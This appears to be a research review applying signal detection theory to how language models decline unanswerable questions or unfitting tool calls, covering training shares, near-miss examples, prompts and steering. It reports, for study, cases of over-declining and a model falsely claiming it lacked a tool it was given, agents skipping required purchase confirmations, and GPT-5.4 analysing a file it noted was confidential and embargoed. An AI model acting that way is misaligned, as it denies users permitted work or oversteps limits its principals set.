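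Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. A reply earned one point if it correctly answered a solvable problem or declined an unanswerable one, and zero otherwise. When the data contained no unanswerable problems, declining could never earn a point. The scoring was identical at the other four shares, so comparing those runs isolates the effect of the share.

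The table shows how often each model declined on three sets of unanswerable questions, first after ordinary training and then after training with 10% unanswerable problems.

| Model | Word problems | Factual questions | Edited competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |
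| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |

The change was very large for three of the four models. It also extended beyond mathematics, to questions such as where all aliens are located, although the training included no factual questions. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. The models may also have become more likely to decline questions of any kind. The tests can't rule this out because they counted declined answers only on unanswerable questions.

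The full range of shares shows where the change happens. These figures are approximate averages over the same three tests.

| Model | 0% or 1% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | under 20% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 10–20% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15% | 15% | 90% | 95% |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 98% when half of the problems were unanswerable. Raising the share of unanswerable problems from 0% to 1% made little difference in any of the four models.

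Models that declined more also became less accurate on solvable problems. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, accuracy mostly fell by five percentage points or less, although the three Qwen models lost 7 to 10 points on a small set of 40 competition problems. At 50%, average accuracy fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama. Some of these losses may come from declining solvable problems, which the study does not report separately. But the unanswerable problems also replaced solvable ones, so at 50% the models got only half as much practice at solving problems.

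### Do models follow the odds?

The best criterion for declining depends on the log-odds of a no-answer case, which rise by 2.4 when the share grows from 1% to 10% and by 2.2 when it grows from 10% to 50%. An observer who follows the odds would therefore shift the criterion about equally in each step. The two models responded less evenly, with most of the change in Qwen2.5-7B coming between 1% and 10% and all of the change in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B coming between 10% and 50%.

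The same shift in the criterion can change how often an observer declines by different amounts, so the comparison has to use actual rates. At a 10% share of no-answer cases, an ideal observer with a sensitivity (d') of 3.1 would decline as often as Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows how often the same observer would decline at the other shares.

| Share of no-answer cases | Ideal observer declines | Qwen2.5-7B declines |
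|---|---|---|
| 1% | 53% | under 20% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 90% | 95% |
| 50% | 94% | 95% |

When no-answer cases make up 10% or more of the training data, the model declines about as often as the formula prescribes. At 1%, it declines far less often than it should. The table weights the two errors equally, whereas the scoring rule of Shi and colleagues does not penalize a model for declining a problem it would have got wrong. Even allowing for this, the ideal figure at 1% stays at about one half. The model's low rate of declining at that share therefore looks like a failure to learn rather than a sensible response to rarity.

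A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can reward only behaviour that a model already sometimes produces. Suppose a model declines one problem in ten, regardless of whether they have an answer. If 1% of 1,000 problems are unanswerable, it will decline about 100 problems and be rewarded for about one of them. Training will then teach it to stop declining before it has had much chance to learn which problems to decline.

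More generally, let s be the share of unanswerable problems and a the model's success rate on solvable ones. A model that can't tell the two apart earns an average of s by declining and (1 − s)a by answering, so declining pays better only if

a < s / (1 − s)

The right-hand side is 1% when the share s is 1%, 11% when s is 10%, and 43% when s is 30%. When s is 10%, training pushes such a model away from declining unless it fails nearly nine in ten solvable problems. When s is 30%, this pressure is much weaker and may reverse.

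This could explain why the smallest model needed a share of 30%. The larger models may have begun with some ability to spot a flawed problem, so their early attempts at declining earned points often enough for the behaviour to persist. If the smallest model had less of this ability, it would have depended more on a high share of no-answer cases. But it was also the only model that its developers had specialised for mathematics, which may have left it with fewer "I don't know" replies to build on. Showing it examples of declining before reinforcement learning would help test this explanation, but Shi and colleagues did not try it.

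The two models that already followed instructions learned faster. They often reached their final rate of declining within 50 training steps, while Qwen2.5-7B took 100 to 150. A model that readily follows the instruction to reply "I don't know" will start earning points for it sooner.

### When a large share is not enough

A 10% share of no-answer cases in training can make a model decline in 80% of no-answer cases, but a larger share doesn't always make models decline more. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Omni-Persona* that models could decline less often after training with a share of nearly 40% than before it.

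Their test gives a model four personal profiles, each with a picture, a voice recording and some text. For example, the model might hear a voice and have to say where the speaker works. In about half of the 750 questions, none of the profiles belongs to the right person, so the model should decline. The wrong profiles have faces similar to the right person's, or voices of the same gender.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni-3B by reinforcement learning with different shares of no-answer cases.

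| Share in training | Declined when the person was absent | Right answers when the person was present |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.6% | 34.0% |
| 0% | 0.6% | 43.0% |
| 37.5% | 26.7% | 40.9% |
| 50% | 63.0% | 24.3% |

A larger share again made the model decline more, but this time it gave up many more right answers. Most of the rise came between shares of 37.5% and 50%, although the log-odds of a no-answer case changed by only 0.5. Such a steep rise is less surprising given that the model distinguished the two cases poorly after training at 37.5%, with a d' of about 0.4. An observer with such weak evidence does best to rely almost entirely on prevalence, and the formula predicts that it would decline in 14% of no-answer cases at a share of 37.5% and 58% at 50%.

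The model declined less often after training with 37.5% no-answer cases than before any of this training, which rarity does not so easily explain. The same happened in three other models. The rate of declining fell from 22.6% to 7.2% in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and from 21.7% to 10.3% and from 14.2% to 10.6% in two versions of Google's Gemma 4.

Scoring explains part of this. Oh and colleagues tried three sets of rewards for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B while keeping the share of no-answer cases at 37.5%. A right answer earned one point in all three sets.

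| Correct decline | Over-decline | False answer | Declined when the person was absent | Right answers when the person was present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 28.8% | 30.9% |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | 8.4% | 39.1% |
| +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 26.7% | 40.9% |

In each row, declining when an answer exists scores as far below a right answer as answering when nothing fits scores below a correct decline. Both gaps are two points in the first row and one and a half in the others. The formula for the best criterion depends only on the ratio of these gaps, so it treats all three schemes alike. Yet the model declined less than a third as often when a correct decline earned half a point instead of a full one. It seems to have responded to the size of the reward for declining, not just to how that reward compared with the alternatives. With one training run for each scheme, though, some of the difference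 could be due to chance.

Another part of the training may have discouraged declining more strongly. One exercise rewarded the model for picking the matching profile. When the researchers removed this reward, the model declined in 61.3% of no-answer cases instead of 26.7%, but it also wrongly declined in 39% of the other cases instead of 15%. Practice at choosing from a list evidently made the model more likely to choose something, and ordinary multiple-choice questions might have a similar effect.

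The results of imitation training, in which a model learns from sample replies, were inconclusive. With about the same share of no-answer cases, training on either 1,000 or 10,000 samples did not make Qwen2.5-Omni-3B decline noticeably more often. It also did not change how often the model answered correctly, so the samples may have been too unlike the test for the model to learn much from them.

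### When no tool fits

Experiments with tool-calling models are a better test of imitation, in which no reward complicates the effect of the share.

In an early experiment from 2024, Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on sets of 10,000 tool-calling samples. They varied the share of no-answer cases, which they created by removing the right tool from the list and replacing the correct call with an empty one. As the share changed, performance on no-answer cases and on ordinary calls moved in opposite directions. The model's overall score on the Berkeley leaderboard was highest when about 10% of the samples had no answer, so the researchers added 7,500 such cases to the APIGen data.

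That 10% balances two kinds of error according to how the leaderboard weights them, so it is not a general recommendation. A test with more no-answer cases would favour a larger share, and Lin and colleagues warn that the figure may change with the model and the data. A 10% share also worked well in mathematics, but the two experiments used different kinds of training and different measures of success, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

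A model can also learn not to call tools without learning anything about which tools fit. In *HobbyLM*, Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan (2026) describe a 500-million-parameter model that called tools far too readily. They added longer conversations to its training data, in which the assistant calls a tool, reads the result and summarises it in prose. The table shows results on two parts of the Berkeley leaderboard, with 150 requests in each.

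| Training data | No call when no tool fitted | Right call when one tool fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Single calls | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| 21% longer conversations | 90.7% | 0.7% |
| Only longer conversations | 95.3% | 0.0% |

After training on the new data, the model almost stopped making correct calls (last column), so the improvement in the middle column doesn't mean the problem was solved. Ganesan and colleagues suggest that the prose summaries taught it that an assistant usually replies in text. The added conversations were not chosen as no-answer cases, so this result doesn't directly test the effect of raising their share. It does show that a model can decline often because it has learned the most common form of reply. The researchers eventually stopped letting the model decide whether to make a call. Whenever a user supplies tools, their software starts the reply with the opening bracket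 of a call.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, ran into the same problem. They trained Qwen3-4B on office tasks, such as moving meetings and answering email, together with about 15,000 published examples of tool use. About 1,750 of the published examples contained stock refusals, such as "I don't have access to tools that...". Before this training, the model made a call in all 400 simple requests that needed one. Afterward, it made no call in 374 of them, and in 255 of those it said that it lacked the tool it had just been given.

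Examples with stock refusals made up only about 8% of the training data. But about 16% of all the examples opened without a call, so the refusals may not have caused the whole problem. Kovalenko and Redchych noticed the problem only on the Berkeley leaderboard, because the model still solved more than 99% of their own office tasks.

### Near-miss cases

Filtering out the stock refusals restored the missing calls, but it also removed examples of correct declining. On 240 leaderboard requests that no tool fitted, the original model declined 213 times and the model trained on filtered data declined 180 times. When the latter wrongly chose a tool, it tended to pick the one closest in topic. For example, it chose a tool for internal rates of return when asked for an external rate of return, and a mortgage calculator when asked about compound interest.

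Kovalenko and Redchych tried two ways to restore the model's tendency to decline. First, they removed the necessary tool from a tenth of the office tasks, so that the right reply was to name what was missing. Second, they created near-miss cases by taking published requests and replacing the original tools with one to three others on similar topics. Given 6,000 of these requests, the untrained model declined 3,831. They then used 1,500 of its declining replies as training samples.

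| Training data | Declined when no tool fitted (of 240) | Made no call when a tool fitted (of 400) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 213 | 0 |
| Unfiltered | 230 | 374 |
| Filtered | 180 | 0 |
| Filtered, with tools missing from some office tasks | 180 | 0 |
| Filtered, with near-miss cases | 215 | 0 |

Removing tools from office tasks made no difference on these requests. On a separate set of 884 requests written by users, it lowered the share that the model declined from 74% to 66%. Near-miss cases restored declining to its original level on the first set and raised it to 78% on the second, slightly below the original model's 81%. They did not make the model withhold simple calls.

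Training on samples with missing tools did help in a harder set of office tasks, where some requests asked the model to reply to a person who had never written. The model trained only on filtered data handled 19% of these requests correctly, while the one trained with missing tools handled 57%. The second model had learned to detect when something was absent, but not when something present was only similar to what the user needed.

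The two remedies differed in more than closeness. The near-miss cases made up about 7% of the training data, compared with about 3% for the tasks with missing tools. The near-miss cases also covered many topics besides office work, and their replies came from the original model, so they may have worked partly by restoring its earlier behavior. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of close and distant cases drawn from the same requests. Still, the missing-tool tasks produced no gain, which suggests that extra no-answer cases can be useless if they are the wrong kind.

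An earlier study with more near-miss cases supports the same conclusion. In *When2Call*, Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025) had a language model write questions that were related to a tool but that the tool could not answer, such as a request for grades when the tool retrieves student records. They also removed necessary details from other requests, so that the correct response was to ask for them. They then trained two Mistral-NeMo-Minitron models on data with two ordinary tool calls for every case in which the model should decline or ask.

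They compared this with preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies to the same request. The table gives results on the Berkeley leaderboard.

| Model | Training | No call when no tool fitted | Right call when a tool fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Ordinary tool data | 41.1% | 57.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | Near-miss cases, imitation | 67.5% | 51.7% |
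| 4 billion parameters | Near-miss cases, preference | 77.4% | 54.0% |
| 8 billion parameters | Ordinary tool data | 36.3% | 62.2% |
| 8 billion parameters | Near-miss cases, imitation | 61.0% | 57.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | Near-miss cases, preference | 78.1% | 62.5% |

Learning to reject tools that almost fit evidently also helped the models reject tools that clearly don't, since Ross and colleagues consider the leaderboard's mismatches mostly obvious. Skill at rejecting obvious mismatches carries over less reliably to harder cases. The tool-calling model xLAM-7B correctly made no call in 79.8% of the leaderboard's no-answer cases, the best result among the open-weight models that Ross and colleagues tested. But it chose the right kind of response to only 42.7% of their own questions, which also require a model to recognise when it should ask for more information.

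Ross and colleagues also tried the easiest way to create no-answer cases, pairing requests with unrelated tools at random. This improved the 4-billion-parameter model's score on their own test, but the model then called tools too rarely when they did fit. They don't give figures for this run, and imitation training on near-miss cases also made the model miss some correct calls, so the advantage of near misses is a matter of degree. It makes sense that near misses would help, because if every wrong tool in training is unrelated to the request, a model can succeed by checking the topic. A near miss has the right topic, so the model has to check whether the tool does what the user asked.

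The same reasoning suggests why a small share of no-answer cases sometimes makes models decline much more often, while a large share sometimes has little effect. When a task requires a compound interest tool, a case that offers only a mortgage calculator teaches the model about the mistake it is likely to make, while a case that offers only a weather forecast does not. Both cases count equally toward the share.

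In the study by Kovalenko and Redchych, near-miss training had the side effect of making the model skip confirmation more often. The models were tested in a simulated online shop with tools they had never seen, where they were supposed to ask for confirmation before buying, cancelling or refunding anything. The original model skipped this step 7 times in 547 tasks, the model trained on filtered data 24 times, and the model trained on near-miss cases 64 times. The near-miss examples showed when to call a tool and when to decline, but not when to ask first. The researchers suspect that contrasting tools that fit with tools that don't sharpened the choice between calling and declining but made the model less likely to ask for confirmation before a call.

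## Do models decline more readily, or tell the cases apart better?

When targets become rare, people miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d') hardly changes. If the rarity of no-answer cases affects models in the same way, training on more of these cases should make models decline more often both when nothing fits and when something does, with little change in d'. A model that had learned to recognise no-answer cases would decline more of them without declining more of the cases that have an answer.

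The rate of correct declining can't show by itself whether a model declines more readily or tells the cases apart better. Suppose a model correctly declines 10% of no-answer questions and wrongly declines 1% of answerable ones, which gives a d' (a measure of how well it tells the two apart) of 1.0. Training then raises correct declining to 80%. If only the criterion moved, so that the model declines more readily but tells the cases apart no better, it will now decline 42% of answerable questions. If it still declines only 1% of them, its d' has risen to 3.2.

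Shi and colleagues saw changes about this large after adding unanswerable problems to mathematics training, but they didn't report how often their models declined solvable ones. With 10% unanswerable problems, accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by five percentage points or less. A model that solves half of its problems would lose 21 points if it declined 42% of them at random. This suggests that either the models became better at spotting unanswerable problems, or they mostly declined solvable problems they would have got wrong, which the scoring did not penalise. Dong and colleagues note that most tests of whether a model should act have the same limitation, because they report a single rate that mixes sensitivity with criterion.

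### Models trained to abstain

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, report both rates. They asked 27 models 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft and searched the game's wiki, as it stood on 31 March 2025, for passages that might help. That version answered 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about things the wiki covered only later, such as how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The older pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armour, so a model should reply that it can't tell. Some models replied that copper horse armour doesn't exist. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure to abstain, because the models had no way of knowing whether it exists.

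They also tested three models that other researchers had trained to abstain. Two were versions of Trust-Align, which Song and colleagues trained to answer only from the documents supplied. The third, Abstain-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and state what was missing. The table compares each with the model it was built from. The two approximate rates are inferred from accuracy figures, and d' and c are calculated from those rates.

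| Model | Declined in no-answer cases | Over-declined | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 35.7% | about 2% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 56.4% | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 57.0% | about 4% | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 57.3% | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 24.1% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 26.9% | 1.8 | −0.3 |

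The Trust-Align models became far more likely to decline, but no better at telling which questions had no answer. The answerable questions that the smaller model declined were barely harder than average. The 27 ordinary models averaged 65.7% accuracy on them, compared with 68.5% on all answerable questions.

The fall in d' is less certain than the shift in criterion. The formulas assume that the evidence is equally spread out in both kinds of case, and if it isn't, a large shift in criterion can by itself change the calculated d'. Trust-Align also learned to decline whenever the documents lacked the answer, even if it could have answered without them. But the search failed to find the right passage for only 9% of the answerable questions, so this can't account for most of the over-declining.

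Thakur and colleagues conclude that training to abstain moves models along the existing trade-off between the two rates, not beyond it. They compare the trained models with the best trade-off that any of the other models achieved. Abstain-R1 did improve when compared with the same model before training. Its prompt alone lowered c from 1.2 to 0.0, with a small loss of sensitivity (d'), and the training then raised d' from 1.4 to 1.8, a gain of about two and a half standard errors.

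Better evidence raised sensitivity much more. Without any wiki passages, the ordinary models declined in 17% of no-answer cases and 9% of other cases on average, so they could hardly tell the two apart (d' = 0.4). With five passages, the rates were 56% and 3% (d' = 2.1). When the models could ask for up to two more searches, both rates fell slightly, to 46% and 2%. This was mostly a change in criterion, which rose from 0.9 to 1.1, while d' fell to 1.9.

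Letting a model reason before it answered could change both d' and c, but the effects differed between models. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, d' rose from 2.0 to 2.4 and c from −0.2 to 0.6. In Qwen3 8B, d' rose by about as much, but c fell from 1.4 to 0.9. In Gemma 4 31B, d' fell from 2.7 to 2.2, mainly because the model started to state that unfamiliar items did not exist.

### Differences between models

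Liu and colleagues calculated d' and c for 17 models on AgentAbstain, the test that pairs each task with a near-identical one on which a software agent should abstain. The table shows four model families.

| Model | Abstained correctly | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52.5% | 1.27 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.0% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0% | 1.37 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.2% | 1.78 | 0.47 |
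| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.0% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.2% | 2.06 | 0.56 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.5% | 1.46 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% | 1.63 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 79.0% | 1.73 | 0.01 |

Abstaining was correct in half of the tasks, so an observer that weighed both errors equally would have had a c of 0. All 17 values of c were positive, which means the models as a group were too ready to act, although the values for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 were too close to zero to show a bias in either direction.

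The models also differed in sensitivity, so the criterion doesn't explain all their failures. The newer DeepSeek model was about as sensitive as the older one but more reluctant to abstain. Liu and colleagues say this is what one would expect from training that rewards action, though they had no data on how DeepSeek trained it. GPT-5.5 was more sensitive than GPT-5.4, but its greater reluctance outweighed this. It abstained correctly on 61% of the tasks that called for it, compared with 68% for GPT-5.4. The newer model would seem worse at recognising when to stop if judged only by those percentages. The Gemini and Claude rows compare models of different sizes, so we can learn little from them about what changes from one generation to the next.

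The software around a model also matters. When Liu and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in a different agent program, which also reached the model through a different provider, it abstained correctly on 92% of tasks instead of 79%, but acted correctly on 70% instead of 76%. A criterion measured this way is a property of the whole system, and training is only one of the things that set it.

### Moving the criterion by itself

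Dong and colleagues tried to change a model's criterion directly. In their test, FlipAct, the model reads a description of a situation and answers whether using a certain tool would be wise. A humidifier helps a very dry room but harms a dangerously wet one, so the model must read the description as well as know what humidifiers do. A fixed rule scores each situation from −3 to 3 by how much closer to normal the tool would bring it. Sensitivity is how steeply the share of "yes" answers rises with that score, and the criterion is the score at which the share passes one half. These measures play the same roles as d' and c but have different units.

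Dong and colleagues tested 44 freely available models. Within a family, sensitivity generally rose with model size. The criterion did not depend on size in the same way, and two releases of Mistral-Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria with opposite signs.

Of the 21 models whose criterion could be measured well, 18 were too reluctant to act, the opposite of what Liu and colleagues found. Some of this reluctance was a preference for the word "no". Sixteen models were also tested with the question reversed, so that "no" meant using the tool, and this preference explained nearly all of the reluctance in four of them. A model's criterion on FlipAct also didn't consistently predict its criterion on other tests, so it is risky to describe a model as generally reluctant to decline. If the scarcity of no-answer cases in training is responsible, its effect must differ between kinds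 of task, which is possible because the mix of examples probably differs too.

The researchers used steering to move the criterion. Steering adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it runs. They derived the pattern from the difference between the model's activity when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no". They then trained an ordinary copy of the model to reproduce the steered model's answers. For comparison, they trained other copies on the correct answers.

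The table gives results on questions the models had not seen in training. In Dong and colleagues' paper, a positive criterion means reluctance to act. The table reverses their signs, so a positive value means reluctance to hold back, as in the rest of the report.

| Model | Sensitivity and criterion before training | After copying steered answers | After training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
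| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, −2.33 | 0.55, +2.11 | 1.09, +0.02 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, −1.88 | 0.73, −0.86 | 1.22, −0.18 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36, −2.17 | 0.35, −0.30 | 1.56, +0.41 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59, below −3 | 0.42, −0.19 | 1.16, −0.08 |

Copying the steered answers made all four models more likely to act but did not reliably change their sensitivity. Accuracy rose by only one to five percentage points. Training on correct answers raised sensitivity, brought the criterion close to zero, and increased accuracy by 17 to 24 points.

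The researchers chose the strength of the steering partly to keep sensitivity the same, so their result shows that training can move the criterion alone, but not that it usually does. The data also don't rule out a moderate change in sensitivity for two of the four models. But on five tests unrelated to the training questions, a measure of sensitivity that doesn't depend on the criterion stayed within 0.02 of its old value in every model.

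The models that had copied steered answers to questions about humidifiers also became readier to act on every other test with a usable score, including one on choosing software tools that removes the function a request needs from the list. Training on correct answers had made models better at judging when to act, but this gain did not carry over. On other tests, those models changed no more consistently than models trained on shuffled answers. Dong and colleagues trained models only towards acting, so their results don't show whether a readiness to decline would spread as easily.

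### Instructions, stated odds and examples

A prompt can also change how readily a model declines. Liu and colleagues added one of two instructions to every task. The short one allowed the model to ask a question or decline if it couldn't complete the request correctly. The detailed one required the model to check for ambiguity, contradictions and missing tools, and to stop if any check failed.

| Model | Instruction | Abstained when it should have acted | d' | c |
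|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | none | 5.4% | 1.49 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | short | 9.9% | 1.72 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | detailed | 11.5% | 1.90 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | none | 7.6% | 1.32 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | short | 14.5% | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | detailed | 9.5% | 1.80 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 18.8% | 1.73 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | short | 29.1% | 1.79 | −0.34 |
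| Claude Opus 4.7 | detailed | 40.7% | 1.77 | −0.65 |

Both instructions lowered the criterion in all three models. This helped the two that had been too ready to act and hurt Claude Opus 4.7, which had been close to neutral. Claude Opus 4.7 handled both tasks of a pair correctly 51% of the time with the detailed instruction, down from 59%.

The detailed instruction also made Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro more sensitive, perhaps because it told them what to look for. The people who wrote the instruction knew which kinds of problem the test contained, so a company that doesn't know what will go wrong should expect a smaller gain.

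Telling people how rare a target is can make them reluctant to report it, even without feedback. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether models use such information by asking them whether a person or an AI wrote each German text. The prompt stated what share of the texts were AI-written. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% changes the odds from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. An ideal observer would raise the log-odds of "AI" by ln(16), or 2.77, for every text.

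The criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, and sensitivity stayed roughly the same, as signal detection theory predicts. A text that gives no clue either way should get a 20% chance of being AI-written under the lower figure and 80% under the higher one, which is a shift of 2.77 in log-odds. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, shifted by less than this, and most of the versions that developers had trained further into assistants shifted by more. A model that shifted by 4 would give the same text 12% and 88%.

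Models can therefore act on stated odds much as people do, and assistants may overreact to them. But the stated odds concerned authorship, not whether a question had an answer. The models also judged authorship poorly, scoring at or below chance in many conditions.

Unlike stated odds, 16 labelled texts in the prompt, half of each kind, reliably raised sensitivity in 8 of 11 tests on short chat messages and 4 of 6 on textbook summaries. Two examples hardly helped. Laubrock suggests that a model learns from the examples which features go with which label in that material. Training on labelled texts had less uniform effects. One model trained on about 2,000 correctly labelled news texts gave better answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its answers on chat messages were the wrong way round. As in FlipAct, better discrimination did not carry over to every kind of material.

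In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*, Sinha and McDonald (2026) tested the effect of a single no-answer example. Doctors had written 614 questions about patients' scans without seeing the reports, and a quarter of the questions had no answer in the reports. Thirteen models had to quote the answer or say that the question was unanswerable. The no-answer example was a near miss, in which the question asked about gallbladder stones but the report described a bile duct stone in a patient whose gallbladder had been removed.

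The table shows the average rates for the 13 models, with d' and c calculated from those averages.

| Examples in the prompt | False answers | Over-declined | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 11.7% | 2.1 | 0.13 |
| Two with an answer | 17.1% | 10.5% | 2.2 | 0.15 |
| The same two and one without | 14.3% | 14.2% | 2.1 | 0.00 |

The no-answer example made models decline more readily (a lower criterion) but barely changed how well they told the cases apart (sensitivity). Over-declining rose in 12 of the 13 models, while false answers fell in only seven. LLaMA 4 Scout accounted for 34 of the net 55 false answers avoided.

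Sinha and McDonald also looked at which answers the models withdrew. These had overlapped with the reference answers almost as well as the answers the models kept, with average scores of 0.70 and 0.75, whereas a model that declines selectively should give up its worst answers first. The difference could be due to chance, though the models may have been modestly selective. The models gave up about three good answers for every false answer they avoided.

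By the usual scoring, these models were already declining too readily before they saw the example. A quarter of the questions had no answer, a false answer lost a full point, and declining a question that had an answer lost about three quarters of a point. With a d' of 2.1, the best criterion under this scoring is about 0.4. The example lowered the average criterion from 0.15 to 0.00, further from the best value, and the overall score fell for 12 of the 13 models. In a hospital, a false answer may well deserve a larger penalty than this scoring gives it, which would justify a lower criterion.

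The experiment used only one no-answer example, so the result may not hold for others. That example was also a third example, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of its content from the effect of having one more example.

### After a long run of answerable questions

A baggage screener's criterion can drift over a session as one harmless bag follows another. The closest equivalent for a model would be a long conversation in which dozens of questions have answers and then one doesn't. The model would have its earlier replies in its context, which it wouldn't if it got each question separately, and it might continue the pattern by answering that question too.

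In the human experiments, people became more reluctant to report a rare category when they received feedback, and sometimes more willing when they didn't. A user who accepts or corrects each reply gives a model something like feedback, so the model would be more likely to become reluctant too. Without those reactions, the model has only its own answers to guide it.

In the radiology experiment, adding two answerable examples to the prompt, a very short version of such a run, hardly changed how often the models declined. The rise in c was in the direction that drift would produce, but it was negligible. Two examples are far fewer than the hundreds of decisions in the human experiments, and the models saw them as finished examples instead of answering them.

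The share of no-answer cases within one prompt made little difference to Gemini 3.6 Flash in the pooled lists of Eltahir and colleagues. But the model saw those questions all at once, so its threshold for declining could not drift from one question to the next. A proper test would put the same no-answer question after zero, ten and a hundred other questions, and do the same with an answerable question to measure how often the model declines when it should answer.

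### When the wrong answer looks right

The comparison with human screeners may be misleading where models fail most, on wrong options that closely resemble a right one. A model may give a false answer in these cases because it can't distinguish the two, rather than because it has a bias against declining.

The Minecraft study offers some support. Each question begins with a short story, such as a player riding a horse towards a fence, which often leads the search to passages about familiar things. When Thakur and colleagues removed the story, the rate at which ten models declined in no-answer cases rose from 50.9% to 57.4%, but their rate of over-declining barely changed. If the models had only become readier to decline, both rates should have risen. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was asked about the Sulfur Cube, a creature that the older wiki did not cover. It correctly declined after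 one search, but after further searches it found a page about the Magma Cube, decided that the two were the same creature, and described the wrong one.

Models failed similarly in FlipAct, accepting tools that would slightly overshoot and leave things no better than before about as often as tools that would help. Changing the criterion can't fix this, because a model would then accept both kinds more often or both less often. Choosing a slight overshoot is arguably reasonable, though, and Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their questions can't settle whether the models or the rule put the boundary in the wrong place.

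Harder no-answer cases raise c even when a model's threshold stays the same, so some of the apparent reluctance to decline on tests with close distractors may also reflect how hard those cases are. Other failures look more like real reluctance. In the tasks where an agent could discover a problem only by using its tools, Liu and colleagues found that 74% of failures came after evidence of the problem had appeared in a tool's output. In one case, GPT-5.4 recognised the reason to stop, noting that a file was confidential and under embargo, but analysed it anyway.

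Most of the 74% are less clear, because a model can have the evidence and still miss what it means, just as radiologists can look straight at a tumour and not notice it. In another task, location records put a person in two places about 7 km apart within ten minutes, which is impossible on foot. None of the models tested flagged this, and several relied on a checking tool that compared only the times.

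A model may also have the information it needs and fail to use it. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity, which separated human from AI texts well even where the models' own answers did not. On this task, the training that turns base models into assistants lowered the sensitivity of the models' answers by 0.34 on average. On a different task, judging whether negated statements were true, the same training fixed poor answers from several base models. A model may therefore be able to detect more than its answers show, and training can raise or lower the sensitivity of those answers.

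Rarity may still be the cause when a model fails to tell the cases apart. A model that seldom meets near-miss cases in training has little chance to learn which details matter, so rarity could lower its sensitivity as well as raise its criterion. Likewise, in the harder face-matching experiments, people became worse at telling matches from mismatches when mismatches were rare. Kovalenko and Redchych's near-miss training fits this account. It made their model decline more often when no tool fitted, but didn't make it withhold any simple calls.

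## Which remedies have been tried in human screening, and which worked?

Many of the remedies psychologists have tried in human screening did little. Several that reduced misses worked mainly by making people more willing to report a target (a lower criterion), which tends to raise false alarms, rather than by making them better at telling targets from non-targets (higher sensitivity, or d').

That can still be worthwhile, depending on how rare the target is. Suppose that four in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer and that readers miss 30% of the cancers. If readers halved their misses, they would find 0.6 more cancers per 1,000 women. If the false-alarm rate also rose by five percentage points, the service would recall about 50 more healthy women, or roughly 80 for each extra cancer found. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the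 low prevalence effect*, cite evidence that the anxiety from a false alarm can last up to a year and that some women later delay or decline screening.

The table lists the remedies that reduced misses in at least one study.

| Remedy | False alarms | Main change | Tested on professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts of frequent targets, with feedback | rose | criterion, sometimes sensitivity too | yes |
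| Fake threats projected into real bags | not public | unknown | yes |
| Catch trials in simulated breast screening | rose | criterion | no |
| Probe trials | no detectable change | where people look | no |
| False feedback about misses | rose | criterion | no |
| Stressing the medical importance of the task | no detectable change | criterion | no |
| Signing a pledge (letter search only) | no detectable change | sensitivity | no |
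| Extra rewards for rare targets | unclear | unclear | no |
| Picking the item most like the target | one in every display without a target | no yes-or-no decision | no |
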